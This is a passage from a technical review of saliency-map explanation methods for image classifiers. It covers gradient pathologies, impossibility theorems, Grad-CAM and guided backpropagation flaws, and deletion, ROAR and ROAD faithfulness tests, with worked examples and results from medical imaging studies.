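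*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect in VGG19, a full-sized network. After the alteration, heat maps computed from the logits tended to highlight the upper left corner regardless of the class, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

The remedy is to take the gradient of a difference between two logits. In the example, (x₁ + 5x₂) − 5x₂ = x₁, so the map is (1, 0) again. With more than two classes, the user has to choose a rival class, and the map for "horse rather than zebra" may differ from the one for "horse rather than car". The gradient of the training loss, −log pᵢ, covers all the rivals at once. Rearranging a formula that Srinivas and Fleuret give, and reversing the sign, we get

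∇ log pᵢ = Σ pⱼ (∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ)

This weights the contrast with each rival by the rival's probability, and g cancels out. But the whole map shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. In the example it is (0.5, 0) at x₁ = 0 and (0.00005, 0) at x₁ = 10. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can easily swamp values this small. The map of the plain difference between two logits doesn't shrink this way.

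*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods like Integrated Gradients do better with logits, methods like Grad-CAM do better with probabilities, and results for gradient methods fluctuate between the two. These findings don't settle which output works best on networks that nobody has tampered with.

A similar change can be made to the input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, adjusted so that their outputs are identical. Their gradients are also identical. But a white pixel has the value 1 in the first network and 0 in the second, so gradient times input can give it a nonzero score in the first but always gives it zero in the second. Integrated Gradients also gives different maps for the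 two networks if the baseline is zero in both, but the same map if the baseline is a black image in both.

Logit gradients in ordinary networks often show recognisable objects, even though they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a network's logits implicitly describe what images of each class look like. If we treat exp(fᵢ(x)) as proportional to the probability density of images in class i, the softmax formula follows from Bayes' rule, and the logit gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class. On this reading, a pixel can score highly because changing it makes the picture more typical of horse photographs, even if the change makes it more typical of car photographs by the same amount and so doesn't affect the choice between the two.

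### What one point can tell us about a function

A gradient describes a function at a single point. Take one pixel with value x, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two classifiers with the logits x and x(1 − x). When the pixel is black, both logits are 0 and both gradients are 1, so the saliency maps are the same. Turning the pixel white raises the first logit to 1 but leaves the second at 0.

Two functions can also be almost equal everywhere but have very different gradients. The function x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its gradient varies between −9 and 11. Srinivas and Fleuret use a ripple of this kind to show that the loss gradient can also be unreliable, even though the logit shift doesn't affect it.

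Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, worked out when a gradient provides information beyond the prediction. Suppose we know that a function f belongs to some class and know its output at the point x₀. Many functions in the class fit this description. If we then learn the gradient of f at x₀, we can discard those with a different gradient there. Günther and colleagues call the gradient informative if discarding them lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures its ability to fit random labels.

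If f is linear, its output and gradient at x₀ determine it completely. But if f can be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient at x₀ gives no information about the output at any other image, however similar. Given any such function that fits a set of random labels, we can change it in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ until it has the required gradient, without changing its values at the labelled points.

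If we know that the gradient is bounded and changes by at most β per unit of distance, then the error of the linear approximation at distance d is at most βd²/2. For x(1 − x), β is 2. If we brighten the black pixel by 0.1, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.1 and the actual rise is 0.09, so the error is 0.01, exactly the bound. At a distance of 1 the bound is 1, which is too loose to be useful. Günther and colleagues also suggest that whoever supplies a map could vouch for its stability by stating a radius around the image and how fast the gradient changes within it. This makes the map informative if the gradients are also bounded, but a bound on their size isn't enough by itself.

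Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave image classification to future work. Their proofs also cover all differentiable functions, which may include some too irregular for training to produce. They would agree that what we can conclude from a gradient depends on what we already know about the function, but evidence that a trained network is smooth near a given image has to come from somewhere other than the map. They expect the same results for SmoothGrad when the noise is small, while Integrated Gradients may behave differently because it covers a longer path.

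### Maps of edges and of regions the network can't use

Nie, Zhang and Patel showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that the clean pictures from guided backpropagation are largely copies of the input.

The analysis starts with a small convolutional network with random weights. A filter w responds to an image patch y only if w · y is positive. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the filters point in random directions. All filters that respond have a positive first value, and their second values are equally likely to be negative or positive. Their average therefore points in the direction (1, 0), the same direction as the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the responding filters with positive weights only. With enough filters, it reproduces every patch, and so the whole image, whichever class the user asks about. The plain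 gradient also includes the negative weights, so the filters cancel and leave noise, which is correct because the network has learned nothing.

Guided backpropagation copies the image less completely when the network is trained. The filters in a trained network's first layer mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges are missing from the map, and later layers remove more. The class still has little effect on the map. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images with a trained VGG-16. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation. When they imperceptibly altered a picture of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", the plain gradient map changed considerably and the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. The distance between two guided backpropagation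 maps may therefore mostly measure how much the edges in the two photographs differ.

Grad-CAM responds to the class, but it can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) traces this to the single weight that Grad-CAM gives each feature map. In the earlier example, the feature map for hooves was (0, 3, 0, 1). If later layers ignore the lower half, the gradient is 1 in both upper cells and 0 in both lower ones, so its average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5 and gets (0, 1.5, 0, 0.5), so the lower right cell scores 0.5 although it has no effect. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead, which gives (0, 3, 0, 0).

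To test this on a realistic network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that its last convolutional layer produces 14 by 14 feature maps, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lower nine rows to the rest of the network. The remaining rows still draw on pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output. They trained the network on ImageNet, where it reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% when those weights weren't set to zero. Then they made images with two objects of the same class, one of them in the region that can't affect the output.

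*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, presented in 2025, gives the results for eight methods. The measure is the Euclidean length of the map inside the dead zone divided by that of the whole map, and it should be zero. Grad-CAM averaged 0.23 on one set of images and 0.22 on the other. EigenCAM did worst, at 0.52 and 0.56, and HiResCAM scored exactly zero on both. A map with the same score everywhere would get 0.49, the square root of 0.24. Grad-CAM therefore favours the part that the network can use, but it still gives some weight to the dead zone.

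Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM gives positive scores on average wherever there is activity in the image, including the masked half. The proof covers an untrained network with more than 20 filters and a single linear layer after the convolution. Real networks rarely have such a mask, and many average each feature map before one final linear layer, which gives every cell of a map the same gradient. Using a single weight for the whole map then loses no information. The problem arises when later layers treat positions differently, as the dense layers of VGG do.

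### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The faults of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM come from particular shortcuts in how they compute a map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients. Completeness is defined as before, and linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

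The theorem concerns questions about how the output responds when a feature changes within some range around its present value. For instance, does the logit rise or fall as a pixel gets brighter? A single pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Let its value be 1 and the baseline 0, so that any complete method must give it the score f(1) − f(0):

| Logit | Gradient at 1 | Effect of brightening the pixel to 1.2 | Score |
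|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | rises | 1 |
| min(1.5x, 2 − x) | −1 | falls | 1 |
| min(1.25x, 1) | 0 | none | 1 |
| max(x, 0.8) | 1 | rises | 0.2 |

The first three functions have the same score but respond differently. The first and last respond identically between 0.8 and 1.2 but have different scores. The score depends on the output at the baseline, which doesn't constrain how the function behaves near the image.

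Bilodeau and colleagues show that for every possible score of a feature and every local behaviour, some model has both. They make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously within a range around its present value, and that the baseline lies outside that range. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviour. Because of this result, using the score alone to tell two behaviours apart is not guaranteed to beat random guessing. The output may not increase with a feature that has a positive score, and it may be sensitive to a feature whose score is zero. The paper also extends the result from single features to groups.

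This is a worst-case result, so the scores could still be useful for the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image collections (handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs). They used the scores to predict whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel. Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were all close to random guessing. The plain gradient did much better on some tabular data. The image test is severe because it concerns single pixels, while people usually want to know about regions.

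The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient perfectly separates sensitive from insensitive features if the changes are small enough. If the model is linear, all the usual methods work. For larger changes, one can run the model many times on altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than the input, five random trials are enough to detect, with a probability of over 90%, that changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark of ten pixels would take roughly 20,000.

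Correlated features cause problems even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the ranking orders every pair of features. If two equally accurate models rely on different members of a correlated pair, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them. The paper's examples use tabular data, but neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so two equally good image classifiers could have quite different maps for the same reason.

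In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested saliency methods on artificial datasets in which logical rules such as AND and OR determine the class, so the correct answer is known. Every method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in at least some scenarios. They attribute part of the problem to reducing the interactions between inputs to one score per input.

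### Why small changes can alter a map

Two photographs can look the same and get nearly the same probabilities, yet have very different maps. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) found that barely perceptible changes to an image could make its map resemble the map of an unrelated image. This was true of all six methods they tried, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP.

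Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. All the images for which a class has the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The more sharply the surface curves, the more a short step along it turns the gradient, even though the score stays constant. On a circle with a radius of 10, a step of 0.01 turns the perpendicular by 0.06 degrees, while on a circle with a radius of 0.01 the same step turns it by 57 degrees. They prove that, in general, the normalised gradient changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. ReLU networks have sharp kinks where units switch on or off, so their curvature can be extreme.

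This suggests smoothing as a defence. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, when they compute the map. This needs only one forward and one backward pass, and it made the maps about as robust as SmoothGrad did. Maps from either method can still be manipulated. The smoothed map also comes from a slightly different function than the one that made the prediction, so its stability comes partly from the replacement.

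### How training changes the maps

Developers can train the network to have smoother gradients instead of smoothing the map afterwards. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi trained three versions of a network on each of three image collections. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small changes chosen to increase its error, so that it learns to resist them. The third had adversarial training and an added block near the start of the network, which blurs the feature maps and adds the result back to the originals.

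The table gives their results for plain gradient maps. Sparsity is higher when a few pixels hold most of the score. Output instability is higher when the map changes a lot relative to the logits. The faithfulness test removes pixels in order of their scores and measures how far accuracy falls, so a higher value is better. Except for accuracy, the figures are averages over 1,000 images that all three versions classified correctly.

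| Images | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial and blurred | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial and blurred | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
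| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial and blurred | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and more stable when the researchers added random noise to the image. But it made them less stable relative to the output, and the blurring only partly reversed this. The gains in faithfulness were small, except on ImageNette with blurring. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, faithfulness fell from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.28 with adversarial training and blurring.

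Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate from 1 to 5 whether each plain gradient map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average ratings were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with blurring. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% chose the third kind as the easiest to understand. These ratings measure plausibility, and the faithfulness scores had barely changed on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the datasets the students' images came from.

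The cleaner maps also come from different classifiers, so they don't explain the ordinary classifier's decisions. On ImageNette, the third version misclassifies a third of the images, while the ordinary one misclassifies fewer than 4%. Faithfulness scores are also hard to compare between versions, because a network that is more robust to damaged images will respond differently to missing pixels, however good its map is.

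Srinivas and Fleuret had run into this problem in 2020, when they tested their idea that logits describe what each class looks like. They trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained normally, one was also trained to make the logits' description fit real images better, one was trained to make it fit worse, and one was penalized for large gradients. They then replaced the pixels with the lowest gradients and measured the remaining accuracy. The versions with a better description or smaller gradients did best, and the one with a worse description did worst.

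To separate the quality of the maps from the robustness of the networks, Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to remove, but measured only the ordinary network's accuracy. The maps from the version with a better description and from the one with smaller gradients still did best, and were better than the ordinary network's own gradient at identifying the pixels that network could do without. This supports the view that such training gives better maps, and not just more robust networks. It also means that a map can score well on a network it wasn't computed from, presumably because the same pixels matter to many networks. A good score therefore doesn't show that a map has captured anything specific to the network it is supposed to explain.

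## Testing saliency maps by changing the image

The faithfulness scores that Bhusal and colleagues and Srinivas and Fleuret reported come from tests that change an image and measure how the classifier's output changes. If a map marks the pixels the output depends on, removing those pixels should change the output more than removing others. Nobody has to decide which pixels ought to matter, so the tests can measure faithfulness separately from plausibility. A classifier always needs a full grid of numbers, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else, and most of the problems with these tests come from the choice of replacement.

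### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) popularised two such tests. They objected to the older practice of checking whether the brightest point of a map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A classifier might recognise a car partly by the road, and that check would penalise a map for correctly showing the road.

The deletion test ranks the pixels by saliency, blacks out the top few and records the probability of the class, then repeats this with the next few until the whole image is black. This gives a curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A good map makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, and here a larger area is better.

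We can divide the photograph of the horse with a tag in the lower left corner into quarters. Suppose a classifier's probability for "horse" is 0.1, plus 0.6 if the tag is visible, plus 0.1 for each visible upper quarter. The upper quarters show the horse and rider. The lower right quarter has no effect, and blurring a quarter has the same effect as blacking it out. One map ranks the tag first, followed by the upper right, upper left and lower right. Another ranks the upper right first, followed by the upper left, the tag and the lower right.

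| Test | Map | Start | 1 quarter | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Tag first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Deletion | Horse first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| Insertion | Tag first | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Insertion | Horse first | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.475 |

We compute the area by averaging the first and last values, adding the three in between and multiplying by the step size. The first row gives 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.275. The map that ranks the tag first scores better on both tests, which is the correct result for this classifier.

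The tests use only the ranking. The maps (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0) and (0.02, 0.03, 0.95, 0) rank the quarters identically, so they get the same deletion and insertion scores, although their absolute differences add up to 0.9. A good deletion score therefore doesn't validate the values people use to calculate distances between maps.

Other tests do use the values. One removes many different sets of pixels and measures how well the total saliency of each set correlates with the change in output. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for ten tests, four that use the values and six that use the ranking, and notes that different tests often give conflicting results. It then trains a second network to produce maps that do well on the tests, and this network beat the existing methods overall on 12 tasks. Its maps can't be trusted more than the tests used to train it.

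Petsiuk and colleagues also used their tests to promote RISE, their own way of making maps. RISE dims random parts of the image to black thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class with a high probability. On ImageNet, with the widely used network ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. But RISE and the deletion test both replace pixels with black. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) repeats the criticism that such tests favour methods that use the same baseline internally.

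### Images unlike the training data

Classifiers are trained on ordinary photographs, so a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike the images they learned from. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if the region restored on a plain grey canvas happens to be oval, the classifier may label it a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred copy. They kept solid colour for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings.

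Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because altered images are unlike the ones it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it. Pixels may therefore be unimportant even if deleting them lowers the predicted probability.

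Some maps may do well on these tests because they find pixels that fool the classifier. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review, removed pixels in order of saliency and filled the gaps in from their surroundings. Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop in the class score. But in one picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the class score, while the picture still looked almost intact. The review treats this as an adversarial example, an image that the network misreads because of a tiny change. The map did find pixels that affected the output, but it didn't show which parts of the dog the network recognised.

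### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of showing a network unfamiliar images. They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the most salient 10% of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Since the new network has seen such images in training, a fall in its accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information about the class.

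They first checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They deliberately used a wrong ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, removing features in this order lowered accuracy quickly, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

On three large collections of photographs, maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using a classifier. Averaging noisy maps with SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain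 why, but they noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

Besides requiring more computation, retraining means that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose that every horse photograph had a tag and that the original classifier used nothing else to recognise horses. A correct map would mark the tag, and ROAR would remove it from every photograph. The new network would then learn to recognise horses by their shape, its accuracy would stay high, and the correct map would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant cues are gone, which is one reason they test several levels of removal. ROAR therefore measures which pixels carry information about the class in a set of photographs, which isn't quite the same as which pixels one particular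 classifier depends on.

### Filling in from neighbouring pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR. In a task where the class is "left" or "right", depending on where an object is, a good map marks the object, so ROAR paints over it with a flat colour. The new network can then classify images by the position of the painted patch, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the good map looks useless.

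Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask showing which pixels were removed, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, and it limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information the mask alone contains about the class. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

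In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels add nothing and the mask reveals the full 1 bit. If the network can detect the painted patch, the mask adds nothing further, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling completely hides where the patch was, the mask would still add 1 bit, so the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which is correct.

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), therefore makes the mask hard to see by filling in removed pixels from their neighbours and adding a little noise. With this filling, Rong and colleagues found that retraining no longer changed the results significantly. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation and lets the test use the original classifier. The rankings of methods also became more consistent. Earlier, a method could rank well when the test removed the most salient pixels first but poorly when it removed the least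 salient first.

Both tests still seem to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, a 2021 paper, ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. When Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation were used to choose which pixels to remove, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better than either, and slightly outperformed the paper's own method. Grad-CAM's small lead disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first released in 2023 and presented at a workshop in 2026, reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD.

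A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar. When a map's top pixels are scattered, removing them leaves neighbours that carry nearly the same information, and ROAD's filling almost restores what was removed. Removing a solid block takes out the neighbours too, so the information in the block is lost. So when Grad-CAM beats the plain gradient on these tests, part of its lead may come from its coarse cells.

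### Removing the most and the least salient pixels first

Another way to deal with strange images is to combine two orders of removal. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, a 2024 comparison of methods that cover parts of an image, notes that the ranking of methods can change with what replaces the removed pixels, whether the most or the least salient pixels are removed first. It therefore uses the symmetric relevance gain, which is the area under the curve when the least salient pixels are removed first, minus the area when the most salient are removed first.

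For the map that ranks the tag first, removing the quarters in reverse order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and an area of 0.725. The gain is 0.725 − 0.275 = 0.45. For the map that ranks the horse first, the gain is 0.475 − 0.525 = −0.05, slightly worse than the average of zero for a random ranking.

If the image's strangeness lowers the probability by the same amount at each step, whichever pixels are missing, it lowers both areas equally and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if some pixels lower the probability more than others merely by turning grey. The gain doesn't remove the effect of smoothness either. As the comparison's title says, smoothing the maps and the way the image was divided into regions mattered more than which method produced the maps.

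Even a perfect removal test can't show whether a pixel contains evidence for the class. Suppose one pixel's value is the evidence for the class plus the brightness of the background, and a second pixel shows only the background. A classifier can subtract the second from the first to recover the evidence. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, a paper from 2023, calls the second pixel a suppressor and faults removal tests for assigning importance to it. The output depends on the suppressor, so a map that marks it is faithful in the sense used here, even though the suppressor contains no evidence for the class.

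### How the choice of test changes the verdict

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. The researchers used 1,022 scans of single breasts, 116 of them for testing, and trained a classifier to label each scan as malignant, benign or free of lesions. The classifier was only moderately accurate, at 57%. They then ran the deletion test with four replacements. Three were fixed intensities: a "black" and a "white" far outside the range of the test scans, and the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, removes patches from the transformer's computation.

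The table gives the area under the deletion curve for five of the rankings, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine gradients with the weights a transformer uses to mix information between patches.

| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
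| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random ranking does about as well as any of the methods and better than HiResCAM. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches are so unlike real tissue that they disrupt the classifier wherever they are. With attention masking, all four methods clearly beat the random ranking, so a researcher who had tried only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps were faithful when another test would have suggested otherwise. The order of Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM varies from column to column, but the differences between them are well within the margin of error.

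HiResCAM does worse than Grad-CAM here with every replacement. This is surprising because, when Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested both methods on a convolutional network, Grad-CAM gave saliency to the dead zone and HiResCAM did not. The networks are very different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a method can avoid one known error and still do poorly on deletion.

The study also found that some methods do better partly because they use the class being explained. When the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of a simple attention map that doesn't depend on the class.

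Convolutional networks need a value at every pixel, so they can't use attention masking, and the question of what to replace removed pixels with remains open for them. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) concludes from experiments that existing tests don't compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully, because each rests on unstated assumptions. The tests are still standard advice. For example, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a set of recommendations from 2026, tells users of RISE to check faithfulness with insertion and deletion or with ROAR.

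### Separating the image, the classifier and the map

A low score can also have causes outside the map. Jaheen tried to separate these causes in the audit of mammograms, which found less saliency on tumours in dense breasts. The audit covered 1,345 malignant views from 751 patients. Jaheen trained 15 classifiers, five of each architecture, so that each view's map could come from a classifier not trained on that patient's images. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 millimetres of the lesion in 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense ones.

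One cause of the difference was the type of lesion. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny specks of calcium, made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in the others, and the maps located them less well than they located solid masses. The table shows how dense breasts differed from the others in the ratio of saliency per pixel in the lesion to saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast, before and after Jaheen adjusted for lesion type, lesion size and other features of the case.

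| Map | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 45% lower | 10% lower |
| Integrated Gradients | 35% lower | 7% higher |
| Covering patches | 59% lower | 32% lower |

Only the last of the adjusted gaps was statistically significant. Jaheen got a better fit to the data by letting the effect of lesion type differ between methods, but all three gaps were then between 11% and 15% and none was significant. The adjustment might also remove too much. Dense tissue can hide masses more easily than calcifications, so the mix of lesions may itself be a result of density.

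Jaheen used three controls to find the source of the unadjusted gaps. The first was the map made without a classifier, which showed that lesions in dense breasts stand out less in the image itself. For the second, Jaheen replaced all the learned weights with random ones. The maps from these networks showed no gap between dense and other breasts, so the gap depends on what the classifiers learned. Jaheen ran this check on all the classifiers for Grad-CAM, but on only one architecture for Integrated Gradients.

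The third control tests whether the classifier relies on the lesion, without using a saliency map. Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and measured how far the malignancy logit fell, then subtracted the average fall after filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This difference was smaller in dense breasts, by 0.34 before adjustment and 0.24 after. The classifiers relied less on the lesion there, so a map that gives little saliency to a tumour in a dense breast may accurately reflect a classifier that partly ignored the tumour.

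Jaheen also tested the maps with ROAD, replacing between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels. The symmetric relevance gain was above zero in 94% to 99% of views, so nearly all the maps ranked pixels better than chance, which is a weak requirement. After adjustment, the gain didn't differ significantly between dense and other breasts. Someone who judged the maps only by whether they marked the tumour would have blamed the saliency methods for a difference that came partly from the images and partly from the classifiers.

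### Planted features

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting a feature that they know the classifier uses. Casper and colleagues (2023) did this with trojans, hidden faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. The correct map is 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. They computed maps with 16 methods from Captum, a software library, and measured the average absolute difference between each map and the correct one. For comparison, they did the same for the output of an edge detector and a map of all zeros.

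Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one almost always lost to the blank map. The exception was the simple method of covering patches of the image, which Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013.

The error measure is partly responsible for these losses to a blank map. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the trigger covers four of them. The blank map is wrong by 1 on four pixels, so its average error is 0.04. A map that gives every trigger pixel a perfect score of 1 and every other pixel 0.05 has an average error of 96 × 0.05 / 100 = 0.048. It loses to the blank map, although anyone looking at it would find the trigger immediately. A map with a score of 1 on a single trigger pixel and 0 elsewhere would win, with an error of 0.03. The result shows that most methods spread saliency over pixels outside the trigger, but not whether a person could still have found the trigger.

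The correct answer is also known in Schwenke and Atzmueller's artificial datasets, where each example is a short list of numbers. Some of the numbers pass through AND, OR or XOR gates that determine the class, and others are irrelevant. If two inputs must both be true for the class to be "yes", both are necessary. The researchers counted a failure whenever a necessary input scored lower than an irrelevant one. They used only networks that had learned their rule with 100% accuracy.

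Averaged over the classes, Integrated Gradients failed least often, in 26% of cases. DeepLIFT failed in 32%, Grad-CAM in 46%, and the worst of the 14 methods, a version of LRP for transformers, in 53%. The hardest gate was XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. When both inputs are true, changing one input makes the result true, but changing both leaves it false, and one score per input can't represent that.

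The same experiments confirm that masks leak information. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, trained new networks on the remaining inputs, and used the rules to calculate how accurate a network could be with only those inputs. Even after allowing for good guesses, the new networks exceeded that accuracy by an average of 4 to 21 percentage points, depending on the method.

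Knowing the rule doesn't fully tell us what a network computes, though. Schwenke and Atzmueller note that changing an irrelevant input probably still shifts the network's numerical output slightly, even when the answer stays right. A map that gives such an input some saliency may therefore reflect the logit accurately even though the input plays no part in the rule. Their inputs are also much smaller than photographs, and they expect XOR-like relations to be rare in real images.

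### Do the maps help people predict a classifier?

If a map shows what a classifier depends on, seeing such maps should help people predict its answers on new images. Colin and colleagues tested this with 1,150 participants recruited online. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images without maps, and did this three times. While studying, some participants saw no maps, some saw maps from one of six methods, and some saw a conspicuity map unrelated to the classifier.

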